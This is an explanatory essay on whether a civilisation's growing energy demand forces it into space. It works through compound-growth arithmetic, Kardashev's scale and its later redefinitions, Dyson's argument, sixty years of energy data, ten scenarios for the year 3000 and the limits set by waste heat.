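# Does a technological civilisation's energy demand grow without bound, and does growth require settling space?

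## What is being claimed, and the arithmetic of growth

Some astronomers, engineers and futurists argue that a technological civilisation cannot remain on one planet indefinitely, because its need for energy will outgrow what the planet can supply. They reason that its energy use grows by some percentage each year, with each increase building on the last, while any planet or star can supply only a finite amount. A civilisation that keeps growing must therefore spread, first around its own star and then to other stars. They apply the argument both to humanity's future and to civilisations that may exist elsewhere in the galaxy.

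Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, gave a popular version of the claim in an interview that Quartz reported. He said a human body burns about 100 watts, while the average person in a developed country uses about 11,000 watts in all. Total energy use, he said, has compounded at a few percent a year for a century or more, and a few hundred more years of that would require covering Earth's whole surface in solar cells. He thought people could either cap their energy use and live off gains in efficiency, which he called "stasis" and thought "very bad", or move out into the solar system, which he thought could support a trillion people.

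In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of the MIT Sloan School and Steven Smith of Blue Origin calculate that energy demand growing at any sustained positive rate exhausts Earth's fuels and exceeds the sunlight that falls on the planet. Further growth then takes the Sun's entire output, and growth beyond that requires "colonizing other star systems".

Much of the literature comes from astronomers who work on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) and start from the physicist Enrico Fermi's question, "Where is everyone?" *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) points out that our galaxy has about 100 billion stars and that life has had about 10 billion years to arise on their planets. If technological civilisations are common and can travel between stars, we should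 therefore see signs of them, and we see none. If growth forces every civilisation to spread, the lack of signs suggests that there are few or none, but if a civilisation can do well without spreading, there may be many that we have not noticed.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument runs together a claim about demand, a claim about supply and a claim about settlement.

The demand claim is that energy use keeps growing and never levels off. Past growth alone does not establish this, as Bezos's own figures show. If all 8 billion people used 11,000 watts each, humanity would use about 88 trillion watts, a little over four times what it uses now. Growth of 2 percent a year would reach that level in about 75 years. Further growth would need more people, or new uses for energy that nobody in a rich country has today. Wright and Mullan's group argue that such growth should be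 expected because life can multiply exponentially until something checks it, and intelligence implies an ability to overcome the checks. *Detectability of Solar Panels as a Technosignature* (2024) takes the opposite view. It argues that humanity could reach a stable population and a high standard of living while using far less than the planet's full supply of energy, and that other civilisations could do the same and would then not need to expand to survive. The two views differ on whether life in general tends to grow up to the limits that physics sets or to settle at a level of consumption that suits it.

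The supply claim is that home resources cannot meet the demand. This depends heavily on whether "home" means Earth or the whole solar system, which has far more resources. A civilisation could outgrow its planet without ever outgrowing its star. Waste heat is also a limit, along with fuel and sunlight. Nearly all used energy ends as heat, which a planet can lose only by radiating it into space, so a planet can overheat while it still has fuel left.

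The settlement claim is that using distant resources requires living where they are. Elon Musk's plan for computing in orbit would use energy from beyond Earth without anyone having to live there. When his rocket company SpaceX announced a merger in February 2026, Musk wrote that "terrestrial solutions" could not meet AI's demand for electricity, and proposed satellites that would run on near-constant sunlight (Fortune, 2026). In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications*, by contrast, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) go from energy growth to settlement. Under the heading "energy-driven colonization", they conclude that if energy use keeps growing as it has, humanity will become a fully spacefaring species, or at least relocate off Earth, by about 2500. Heat gives some support to that conclusion. Energy that satellites collect in space and beam down still warms Earth when people use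 it there, so past a certain point the use has to move off the planet along with the collectors, though machines could move instead of people.

The word "must" is also ambiguous. Bezos says that he would dislike a cap on energy use, not that one is impossible. His argument shows at most that people who want energy use to keep growing will need resources from space. Nachtrieb and Smith's results are similarly conditional, because they assume the growth rate and calculate what follows from it.

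### Power, expansion and internal growth

Energy is measured in joules. Power is the energy used per second, and one watt is one joule per second. Humanity used about 633 exajoules in 2024 (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), an average of about 20 trillion watts, or 20 terawatts (TW). The distinction between energy and power matters because a deposit of coal or uranium holds a limited number of joules and is gone once burned, while sunlight lasts as long as the Sun does but can't be used faster than it arrives.

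Expansion is any use of matter or energy from beyond the home planet. Colonisation is lasting, self-sustaining settlement somewhere else. A company that mined an asteroid with robots and shipped the metal to Earth would be expanding without colonising. The SETI literature often blurs this distinction. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (2018) treats "settle" and "colonize" as synonyms for the hypothetical spread of a species through space, and notes that some writers avoid "colonize" because it recalls the European empires. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Jason Wright recommends dropping "colony" and related words altogether. "Settlement" has the same meaning without the association with empire.

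*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis, 2025) separates growth in energy use from growth in territory. A technosphere is the whole of a planet's technology, and the paper describes each possible technosphere by its annual energy use and the size of its domain. The domain is the largest region from which the technosphere can draw resources, whether or not anyone lives there. At one extreme a civilisation widens its domain while its energy use stays flat, and at the other it uses more and more energy inside a fixed domain.

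They then place on this map ten scenarios for humanity a thousand years from now, which Haqq-Misra had worked out earlier with other co-authors. In the "Golden Age" scenario, the domain stretches from Venus to Neptune, but energy use is only about a third higher than today's. In "Restoration", humanity keeps to Earth and uses half as much energy as now. Only one of the ten exceeds the level of a Type I civilisation, which, in the modern reading of the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev's scale, has a whole planet's power at its disposal. The scenarios were invented and then checked for consistency, so they give little indication of what is likely. But they make it plausible that territory can grow a great deal without energy use growing to match.

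Internal growth is growth in computation, experience or wealth without matching growth in territory. It can come from using more energy at home and from getting more out of each joule. Economists measure something close to the latter and call it decoupling. According to the physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), world output has grown by roughly 3 percent a year while energy use has grown by about 2 percent, because the energy used per dollar of output falls by about 1 percent a year.

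Murphy doubts that the economy can keep growing for long once energy use stops rising. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources at that point, and this part stays the same size while the whole economy grows tenfold each century. Physical goods would make up 5 percent of the economy after one century and half a percent after two. Food and energy would then cost next to nothing, which Murphy thinks is absurd for necessities in limited supply, since one person could buy them all and raise the price. This argument about prices sets no direct limit on growth in computation or experience, where the obstacles would be physical, such as the minimum energy a computation requires.

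### "Without bound" and "exponentially"

A quantity grows without bound if it eventually passes any level, however high. It grows exponentially if it rises by a constant percentage each year, so that it doubles at regular intervals. People often treat the two as the same, but growth by a fixed amount each year is also unbounded, and each doubling then takes longer than the last.

If a civilisation uses 20 TW and its use grows by 2 percent a year, it adds 0.4 TW in the first year and matches all the sunlight that Earth intercepts, about 173,000 TW, after roughly 450 years. If it instead adds 0.4 TW every year, it takes about 430,000 years to reach the same point. At this rate, matching the Sun's entire output would take about a million billion years, some 100,000 times the Sun's lifetime. Linear growth has no upper bound, but the Sun would burn out long before the civilisation needed all of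 its light. Growth must therefore be exponential, or at least much faster than linear, and not merely unbounded, to force a civilisation to other stars.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues suspect that the expectation of endless exponential growth comes partly from the period after 1950, when many measures of human activity rose sharply at once.

### How long a given increase takes

If demand grows at a constant rate *r*, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor *F* = e^(*rt*), where e is the number 2.718... Solving for the time gives

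*t* = ln(*F*) / *r*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes the exponential, and *r* is written as a fraction, so 2 percent is 0.02. At 2 percent growth, a doubling takes ln(2)/0.02 = 0.693/0.02, or about 35 years. A millionfold increase takes ln(1,000,000)/0.02 = 13.8/0.02, or about 690 years.

| Growth per year | Doubling | Thousandfold | Millionfold | From 20 TW to the Sun's whole output |
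|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 69 years | 691 years | 1,382 years | about 3,060 years |
| 2 percent | 35 years | 345 years | 691 years | about 1,530 years |
| 15 percent | 4.6 years | 46 years | 92 years | about 204 years |

The formula assumes that growth compounds continuously. If it compounds once a year, the divisor is ln(1 + *r*) instead, and the millionfold increase takes 698 years at 2 percent and 99 years at 15 percent. The difference is trivial for questions like these.

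The radio astronomer Robert Gray (2021), in *How Far Can Civilization Go?*, gets similar figures at 1 percent growth a year, starting from humanity's 17 TW in 2015. Reaching 10,000 TW, which he takes as the planetary level, would take roughly 600 years, and reaching the stellar level would take 3,000. Nachtrieb and Smith base the 15 percent row on the recent growth of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, whereas energy use as a whole has grown at about 2 percent a year.

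If demand grows at a constant rate *r*, making a resource a thousand times larger adds ln(1,000)/*r* to the time until demand reaches it, whatever the resource's original size, because that time depends on the logarithm of the size. At 2 percent growth a year, this adds about 345 years.

Al Bartlett illustrates this in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978) with bacteria that double in number every minute. A single bacterium put in a bottle at 11:00 has filled it with its descendants by noon. At 11:59, when the bottle is half full, three more empty bottles become available, quadrupling the space. All four are full at 12:02. Murphy (2022) applies the same reasoning to planets in a textbook on energy. At 2 percent growth, a second Earth would allow growth to continue for another 35 years.

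The same is true of fuel stocks. The largest on Earth is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen in seawater that could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that it holds 15.8 trillion exajoules, enough for 25 billion years at today's rate of use. If use grew by 2 percent a year, it would last about 1,000 years, and a thousand times as much deuterium would last about 1,350. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches Earth, but using all of it instead of only Earth's share would allow less than 1,100 more years of growth at 2 percent.

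Errors in resource estimates therefore matter little here compared with errors in the growth rate. If the rate is half what a forecaster assumed, every waiting time in the table doubles. A rate that keeps falling has an even larger effect. If energy use grows at 2 percent a year for a century, 1 percent for the next, and half a percent for the one after, with the rate continuing to halve each century, use rises every year but never passes about 55 times today's level, or 1,100 TW. That is less than 1 percent of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. When Nachtrieb and Smith write that "any positive growth rate" exhausts the solar system, they mean a constant rate.

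Murphy runs almost the same calculation as Nachtrieb and Smith. At 2.3 percent annual growth, which he chooses because it gives a tenfold increase each century, humanity would use the Sun's whole output in about 1,400 years and that of every star in the galaxy about 1,100 years later. Since light needs 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, he concludes that growth in energy use will stop, and probably early. Nachtrieb and Smith get similar numbers but see "a looming engineering necessity" to build beyond Earth. They also accept that the speed of light eventually ends exponential growth, so the dispute is over how far growth will get. The formula cannot settle that, because the growth rate *r* is an input.

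## Kardashev's 1964 projection and the record since

The growth rate that later writers have borrowed most often, 1 percent a year, comes from "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations", a 1964 paper by the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev. Astronomers remember the paper for its scale of civilisations, which Ćirković (2016) calls perhaps the worthiest legacy of SETI's "founding fathers". Its main subject, though, was radio communication. According to *The Kardashev scale*, a guide on Space.com, Kardashev was calculating how powerful a signal from any point in the universe would have to be for the radio telescopes of his day to detect it.

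A civilisation that doesn't know where its listeners are has to broadcast in every direction. The signal thins out as it spreads, so a telescope ten times farther away receives a hundredth of the power. Kardashev's answer was about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the whole output of the Sun. He sorted civilisations by the power they could command, and estimated how long growth of 1 percent a year would take to reach each level:

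| Type | Kardashev's description | Power | Time from 1964 at 1 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Close to Earth's technological level in 1964 | 4 × 10^12 watts (4 TW) | Already there |
| II | Able to harness the energy its own star radiates | 4 × 10^26 watts | 3,200 years |
| III | In possession of energy on the scale of its own galaxy | 4 × 10^37 watts | 5,800 years |

In *What Kardashev Really Said*, a close reading of the paper, Nielsen (2014) points out that Kardashev expected Type II and III civilisations to transmit and Type I civilisations such as ours to listen.

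The times follow from compound growth. The Sun's output is 10^14 times 4 TW, and at 1 percent a year energy use grows by that factor in ln(10^14)/ln(1.01), or about 3,240 years. A galaxy's output is 10^11 times larger still, which takes another 2,550 years. The speed of light makes this second time impossible to achieve. Kardashev admitted that such powers "seem to be inordinately high", but he saw "no reasons" why the growth of energy use should slow substantially.

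Kardashev gave no further argument for endless growth. Jacob Haqq-Misra, George Profitiliotis and Ravi Kopparapu, in the first of two 2025 papers titled *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, object that he found no reasons for a slowdown because he never connected energy use to anything people need it for. Kardashev called his estimates tentative, and a rough extrapolation was enough for his purpose, since he only had to show that transmitters as powerful as a star were conceivable.

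### Dyson's argument from population

Four years earlier, the physicist Freeman Dyson had described civilisations that use the energy of a whole star, and he did give a reason for such growth. In *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* (1960), Dyson argued that "Malthusian pressures" would drive any intelligent species to use all the resources it could get. The phrase refers to the economist Thomas Malthus's view that population tends to grow until it reaches the limit of the food supply.

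Preposterous Universe's *No Dyson Spheres Found Yet* (2008) reprints Dyson's arithmetic. If population and industry grow by 1 percent a year, they expand by a factor of 10^12 in about 3,000 years. Jupiter is the largest stock of building material in the solar system outside the Sun, and taking it apart would need about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, its mass would make a shell 2 to 3 metres thick, which Dyson thought enough to live on and to hold the machinery for collecting sunlight. He concluded that, barring accidents, an industrial species should within a few thousand years occupy "an artificial biosphere which completely surrounds its parent star". Later writers usually replace the shell with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit the star and capture most of its light.

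Kardashev named Dyson's sphere as an example of what a Type II civilisation might build. Dyson's species needs room as well as power, so its expansion is colonisation from the start, whereas a Type II civilisation needs only the power, and nobody has to live among the collectors.

Dyson's arithmetic shows that a species could build the sphere. It would need to only if its population grew until resources ran short, and the record since 1960 doesn't support that assumption. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 percent. Growth has fallen furthest in the countries where food and energy are most plentiful, the opposite of what Malthusian pressure would produce.

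### Other reasons to expect endless demand

Energy use can still grow after population levels off if each person uses more. In *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on his blog Do the Math, Murphy, who thinks that growth must end, explains why people expect it to continue. Growth has brought better health care and a more convenient life, and the expectation of more growth gives people a reason to invest and lenders a reason to lend. Everyone alive has known growth, as did their grandparents, so a future without it is hard to imagine. These are good reasons to think that people would resist an end to growth, but they don't show that the energy a person wants has no limit.

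Competition could keep demand growing even if everyone were satisfied. A state or company that uses more energy can out-produce or out-fight one that uses less, so none can safely be the first to stop increasing its use. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu describe today's technology as the product of competition, with nobody planning for the planet as a whole. This pressure lasts only while there are rivals, and an agreement or a single world government could remove it.

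Computing may have the weakest natural limit on its energy demand, since a civilisation has no obvious point at which it has computed enough. In the second *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* paper, Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis sketch a future in which the exponential energy demands of computing gradually heat Earth and turn it into a fusion-powered "(post)planet". They also mention that artificial intelligence could instead raise efficiency so fast that a civilisation keeps developing without exponentially more energy. The outcome depends on whether demand for computation grows faster than the energy per computation falls.

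Sixteen years after projecting a galaxy's worth of power, Kardashev based energy demand on the search for knowledge. In *Strategies of Searching for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Kardashev (1980) defines a civilisation by its ability to gather and analyse new information, and suggests that the range of problems to solve is probably unlimited. He expects this work to need high energy but doesn't think it requires spreading out. He sees little reason to expand if the universe is much the same everywhere. A larger civilisation also takes longer to pass information between its parts, so he thinks two distant civilisations would do better to merge and occupy less space. Advanced civilisations might study the smallest scales of matter and send expeditions only to the most interesting places.

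### How Type I moved

By Kardashev's definition, humanity was at or near Type I in 1964 and now uses about five times the power he gave for that type. Gray likewise defines the original Type I as the energy available to humanity in 1964. Yet most accounts today place humanity far short of Type I.

Nielsen traces the change to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who in 1973 proposed decimal steps between the types because he thought the gaps were too wide. Sagan put Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts, or 10,000 TW, and added a tenth of a type for every tenfold increase. This made the Earth of his day about Type 0.7. He was counting the power a civilisation could use for interstellar communication, and gave no reason for choosing 10^16 watts for Type 1.0.

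Later definitions of Type I brought in sunlight. In 1994 the SETI researcher Guillermo Lemarchand equated Type I with the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 17 times Sagan's figure. By 2008 the physicist Michio Kaku was describing Type I civilisations as ones that use all the sunlight striking their planet and can perhaps also harness volcanoes and control earthquakes. Nielsen considers these ideas worthwhile but finds none of them in Kardashev's paper. The confusion persists. A 2026 paper by the astronomer Sebastián Gurovich describes Type I as using all the energy available on a planet and, in the same sentence, gives Kardashev's figure of 4 TW.

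In 2020 Gray published an extended scale that turns Sagan's decimals into a formula:

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Here *P* is power in watts and log₁₀ is the logarithm to base 10, which for a round number such as 10^16 is the exponent, 16. A civilisation using 10^16 watts is therefore Type 1.0. Gray rated Earth at 0.61 in 1900, 0.71 in 2000 and 0.72 in 2015. Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) reports a calculation by Jiang and colleagues that gives 0.728 for 2018, and the 20 TW used in 2024 gives 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, humanity would have to use 500 times as much power as now to reach Type 1.0, although 0.73 looks like nearly three quarters of the way.

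The move turned Type I from a description of what humanity was already using into a stage that humanity has yet to reach, which makes it easier to read the scale as a path that every civilisation follows. The higher types are ambiguous too, as Nielsen notes. Kardashev defined Type II both by a fixed amount of power, 4 × 10^26 watts, and by the output of a civilisation's "own star", but stars vary enormously in brightness. A civilisation around a dim red dwarf could capture all of its star's light and fall far short of that figure.

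### Sixty years of data

Gurovich (2026), in *Kardashev's Conundrum*, tests the 1 percent rate against annual figures for world energy production from 1965 to 2024. Over that period, power rose from 4.95 TW to 20.16 TW. He compares growth of exactly 1 percent a year, exponential growth at the best-fitting rate, and linear growth.

Growth of 1 percent a year fits the data badly. Starting from Kardashev's 4 TW, it would have raised energy use to only 7.3 TW by 2024. The best-fitting exponential grows by 2.01 percent a year, and the best straight line adds 0.244 TW every year. Each accounts for 98.7 percent of the variation in the data. Gurovich also compares them on a standard measure of how well a model predicts data it hasn't seen. The line scores better by 5.5 points, but the uncertainty in that difference is about 18 points, so neither model is clearly better.

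The two curves nearly match up to now but soon diverge. Extended from 2024, the line reaches about 27 TW in 2050 and 39 TW in 2100, while the exponential reaches 34 TW and 93 TW. The exponential reaches the Sun's output around the year 3550. The line takes about 1.6 × 10^15 years, more than 100,000 times the present age of the universe. The last six decades of data can't show which curve is the better description, but a few more decades may.

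Gurovich's data don't support his conclusion that he has statistically falsified the exponential growth on which the idea of a Type II civilisation rests. He shows that energy use grew by about 2 percent a year instead of 1, which is still exponential growth. As he points out, Kardashev's 1964 paper uses 1 percent only as a cautious figure for the very long run, and cites a forecast of 3 to 4 percent a year for the following sixty years from a 1948 book by Palmer Putnam. Sixty years of faster growth is therefore weak evidence about the rate Kardashev assumed for the next three thousand years.

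Gurovich also says that energy growth has been "sub-exponential", meaning slower than any constant percentage, although his comparison does not distinguish this from exponential growth. Some evidence supports him. The rise from 4.95 to 20.16 TW averages 2.4 percent a year, more than the fitted 2.01 percent, because growth was faster in the early decades than in the later ones. Linear growth also slows in percentage terms. An increase of 0.244 TW a year was nearly 5 percent of the energy used in 1965 but only 1.2 percent of the energy used in 2024. If the slowdown continues, the exponential projections will fail, but Gurovich's test does not settle whether it will continue.

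He also objects that energy use fell in some years, such as 2009 and 2020, and that good and bad years tend to cluster. Growth by a constant percentage every year can't produce either pattern, but neither can growth by a constant amount, and a projection over thousands of years needs only the long-run average to hold.

Gurovich rules out exponential growth on physical grounds, not from the data. He argues that its waste heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within about a thousand years, and that growth on any finite stock of resources must level off. Both arguments concern a civilisation that stays on its home planet, and people who believe that growth forces expansion already accept them. Gurovich allows that expansion onto "a stellar or interstellar resource base" might restore exponential growth, so the main question remains open.

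It is also not clear that the data pose a conundrum. He calls the straight line's projection of 10^15 years "cosmologically absurd" and takes it as a sign that something is wrong with the model. The simpler reading is that a civilisation growing along that line never becomes Type II, which involves no contradiction. He relies on that reading himself when he argues that Dyson swarms are probably rare.

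His own solution is to measure civilisations by their power divided by the number of calculations the Bitcoin network performs each second, as a rough gauge of how well they turn energy into computation. From 2009 to 2024 the world's power use changed by about 30 percent, while Bitcoin's computing rate grew by a factor of about 10^14. Changes in the new measure therefore reflect almost entirely the growth of Bitcoin, and do not show whether demand for energy will keep growing.

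Gurovich repeats the analysis using a different method of counting energy from nuclear, wind and solar power and gets 1.85 percent instead of 2.01 percent. He also rightly warns that the 60 points describe only one civilisation and carry less information than they seem to, because each year's figure depends on the previous year's.

Past forecasters have tended to choose growth rates that suited their own time. In 1975 the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner assumed 7 percent a year, which the data then indicated, according to the second *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* paper. Murphy's blog post starts from a long-run average of 2.9 percent. From today's 20 TW, demand would match the Sun's output in about 440 years at 7 percent and 1,050 years at 2.9 percent.

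### Ten futures a thousand years from now

Every projection so far assumes one rule of growth and applies it for centuries or more. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu instead built their ten scenarios by starting from kinds of society and deriving the energy use of each.

They began by listing how future societies could differ. The economy could be one of scarcity or plenty, power could lie with one ruler, a few, everyone or no one, and society could be hierarchical or not, which gives 16 combinations. Five features of a society's technology, such as where in space most of it is located and how far it overlaps with living nature, can combine in 360 ways, which makes 5,760 possible futures in all. The researchers then scored pairs of features for consistency and discarded those that clashed, such as rule by one person in a society without hierarchy. Claude, a language model made by the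 AI company Anthropic, drafted arguments for and against each pair. Some of its assessments were wrong, and the researchers made the final decisions. After they removed mismatches and merged nearly identical futures, ten remained.

For each of the ten, they wrote a history of the next thousand years, chose a population for every inhabited planet or moon, and worked out how people there would meet basic needs such as food and protection. They calculated energy use at 75 billion joules per person per year, or about 2,400 watts, which is enough for a good life today. The results below show yearly energy use converted to power. The Kuiper belt is a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, and the heliopause is the outer edge of the region filled by the Sun's wind of particles.

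| Scenario | People | Power | Reach | Growth per year at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living with the Land | 400 million | 1 TW | Earth | None |
| Restoration | 4 billion | 10 TW | Earth | None |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | 25 TW | Venus to Neptune | None |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion | 60 TW | Earth to Moon | Growth and collapse by turns |
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | 60 TW | Venus to Neptune | 0.12 percent |
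| Out of Eden | 30 billion | 60 TW | Mercury to heliopause | None |
| Transhumanism | 40 billion | 100 TW | Venus to Kuiper belt | None |
| Wild West | 100 billion | 250 TW | Earth to asteroid belt | 0.26 percent |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | 600 TW | Venus to Kuiper belt | 0.35 percent |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 300,000 TW | Mercury to heliopause | 0.98 percent |

In five of the ten scenarios, growth has stopped. In two of those, Living with the Land and Restoration, it stopped after a collapse, and energy use is lower than humanity's is now. The figures for Ouroboros, which alternates between growth and collapse, describe the period before a collapse.

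Only the Deus Ex Machina scenario comes close to Kardashev's 1 percent. In it, sentient artificial intelligence leaves Earth to humans, builds huge structures across the solar system, including parts of a Dyson swarm, and starts to explore other stars. The paper attributes the growth to machines and concludes that rapid growth isn't inherent to human futures. After a thousand years, this civilisation still uses less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

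The table's totals use a fixed 75 billion joules per person per year, on the assumption that gains in efficiency will cancel out any rise in what people want. Energy use can then grow only if population grows, so the arguments from income and computing don't affect the totals. If everyone used the 11,000 watts that Bezos gives for a person in a developed country, every total would be more than four times as large. The population of Deus Ex Machina includes about 200 trillion artificial minds, each allotted as much energy as a human, although nobody knows how much an artificial mind would use.

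The three slow-growing scenarios also support the idea of limits less than they first seem to. If Big Brother is Watching kept growing at 0.12 percent a year, it would need the Sun's whole output in about 25,000 years, and Sword of Damocles would need it in about 8,000. These times are short compared with a star's life, so slow growth only postpones the point at which a civilisation outgrows its star. The authors doubt, however, that Big Brother is Watching would last that long, because they think its autocratic government would eventually bring it down.

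The paper calls all ten constructed futures plausible but does not judge which are more probable, so the fact that five are stable doesn't imply a 50 percent chance of stability. It also says that other researchers who followed the same steps might invent different worlds. The exercise shows that people can describe a coherent, technologically advanced future without endless growth, though its coherence rests on the judgement of the researchers who scored the combinations.

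### The luminosity limit, and why reach and energy come apart

The second *Projections* paper uses the ten scenarios to reinterpret Kardashev's types as ceilings. Its authors define the luminosity limit as the most energy that a civilisation could collect from starlight within a region of a given size. To estimate it, they take Gray's extended scale, which adds a Type IV for the observable universe, and give each type a radius. They then fit a line between the planet and the universe:

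*E* ≈ 10^13.4 × *R*^1.5

*E* is the maximum energy in joules per year and *R* is the radius of the region in metres. A region ten times wider has a ceiling about 32 times higher. For Earth's own radius, the formula gives about 4 × 10^23 joules a year, about 650 times what humanity now uses. According to the paper, no real civilisation could reach the ceiling exactly, because some of the energy it collects always ends up as waste.

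They call this a "hard limit", but the formula is only a rough guide between the points they fitted. A Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would catch all of the Sun's light, about 1.2 × 10^34 joules a year, which is about 8,000 times what the formula allows for a region of that radius. The true limit rises in jumps, because a civilisation that has surrounded its star gains almost no extra starlight until it reaches the next one.

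A civilisation could also, in principle, get far more power from a star than the star emits as light, by drawing its matter onto a dense companion, though this would use the star up. A white dwarf, the dense remnant of a star like the Sun, can release about 2.4 × 10^38 joules a year in this way, some 20,000 times the Sun's output. Vidal has suggested that some pairs of stars in which this happens might be living or technological systems, which he calls "stellivores". Astronomers know of many such pairs and explain them without any technology.

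All ten scenarios lie far below the limit. Golden Age, despite its reach, uses about one part in 15 trillion of the Sun's output. Kardashev was concerned with energy, but the authors say many later writers assumed that a civilisation's territory would grow in step with its energy use.

A civilisation's reach depends on where its ships and robots can go and what they can bring back, while its energy use depends on how many inhabitants it has and how much each of them uses. In Golden Age and Wild West, artificial intelligence runs asteroid mines without settlers, which extends the reach by hundreds of millions of kilometres but adds very little to power demand.

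The paper also gives a reason why reach might grow before energy use. People who want to keep Earth's biosphere alive can't increase energy use very far at home, because the waste heat and spent material would overwhelm it. They would first have to find somewhere else to put that waste, perhaps an uninhabited industrial "service world" such as Mercury. All ten scenarios preserve both humans and Earth's biosphere, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the set towards wide reach and modest energy use. A civilisation willing to sacrifice its planet could instead use far more energy within a small territory.

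## How long a planet can absorb the heat of growth

A civilisation that stays on its planet faces a limit that no new energy source can remove, because nearly all the energy it uses ends as heat. Power stations that burn fuel or split uranium turn only 30 to 40 percent of their heat into electricity, according to Murphy's blog post *Galactic scale energy Part 2*, and release the rest into air or water. The electricity soon becomes heat too. Friction turns a motor's work into heat, a lamp's light warms the walls, and a computer chip gives off as heat almost all the energy it draws. Greater efficiency gets more use out of each joule, but the joule still ends as heat. The exceptions, such as radio signals that escape into space, are small.

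A planet radiates this heat into space, mostly as infrared light. The power a surface radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, measured in kelvin (K) from absolute zero. If a planet must radiate more heat, it warms until its radiation balances the new total. The warming is small at first, because 1 percent more heat raises the absolute temperature by only about a quarter of a percent. But Do the Math points out that if growth continued until a civilisation generated the Sun's whole output on Earth, the ground would be hotter than the surface of the Sun, because Earth has less area to radiate from.

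### Budyko and von Hoerner

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko raised the problem in a paper on ice ages, *The effect of solar radiation variations on the climate of the Earth* (1969). He wrote that if energy use kept growing at the rate of the time, within two hundred years its heat would be comparable with the energy arriving from the Sun. The paper gives no rate, but about 5 percent a year produces that result. Budyko concluded that the ice sheets would probably not advance again and that the polar ice might melt. As Schrag explains in *A Faulty Foundation Supports a Powerful Idea*, the paper's main claim, that volcanic activity caused the past changes in climate, is false, but the remark about heat doesn't depend on it.

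Others had applied the same reasoning to human bodies. When the world had about 3 billion people, Time reported the British physicist John Fremlin's view that the heat from people's bodies, rather than a shortage of food, would finally stop population growth.

Von Hoerner (1975), in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion*, calculated how soon growing energy use would overheat Earth. He assumed that the planet could warm by about 1 degree without severe changes to sea level, cloud and rainfall. That is 0.3 percent of its absolute temperature, which allows humanity to add about 1.2 percent to the heat from sunlight, or 2,100 TW. Humanity was then using 6.6 TW, 1/317 of that limit. If its energy use grew by 7 percent a year, as the West's was growing, it would reach the limit in 82 years.

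His physics has held up better than his assumed growth rate of 7 percent a year. At that rate, world energy use would have risen from its 1972 level to about 250 TW by 2024, but it reached only 20 TW. If it grows by 2 percent a year from today's level, it will reach his limit in about 230 years.

### The energy balance

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple equation for the warming. It sets the heat that reaches each square metre of a planet's surface equal to the heat that leaves it:

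*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + ½*εσT*⁴ + *Q* = *σT*⁴

*S* is the strength of sunlight at the planet's distance, 1,360 watts per square metre for Earth. The 4 appears because a planet's surface has four times the area of the disc over which it catches sunlight. *A* is the albedo, the share of light that the planet reflects, about 0.3 for Earth. *T* is the surface temperature and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, so *σT*⁴ is the infrared that each square metre of the surface gives off. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction *ε* of that infrared and sends half of what it absorbs back down, which is the greenhouse effect. *Q* is the waste heat per square metre.

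Moving the greenhouse term to the right gives

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = (1 − *ε*/2)*σT*⁴

Without waste heat, the same equation holds with *Q* = 0 and a lower temperature *T*₀. Dividing one equation by the other removes both *σ* and the greenhouse term, and leaves the warming:

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q*/(*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1]

For Earth, *T*₀ is 288 K (15 °C) and the absorbed sunlight, *S*(1 − *A*)/4, is 238 watts per square metre, so the formula becomes 288 × [(1 + *Q*/238)^(1/4) − 1]. When *Q* is small, each watt per square metre adds about 0.3 degrees.

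The heat from humanity's 20 TW of energy use, spread over the planet's 510 trillion square metres, comes to about 0.04 watts per square metre. That warms Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases that people have added trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat contributes almost nothing to present global warming. If energy use grew 2 percent a year, waste heat would match the present effect of those gases in about 210 years, even if carbon emissions ended.

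Dividing 10 watts per square metre of waste heat by 238 gives 0.042. The fourth root of 1.042 is 1.0103, so Earth warms by about 1 percent of 288 K, or 3 degrees. Waste heat would have to grow 250-fold to reach that level. Since ln(250) is 5.5, this takes about 280 years at 2 percent annual growth and 550 years at 1 percent. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Warming | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Power used | Time from now at 1 percent | At 2 percent |
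|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 degrees | 10 | 5,100 TW | 550 years | 280 years |
| 6 degrees | 20 | 10,400 TW | 620 years | 310 years |
| 12 degrees | 42 | 21,500 TW | 700 years | 350 years |
| 42 degrees | 172 | 88,000 TW | 840 years | 420 years |
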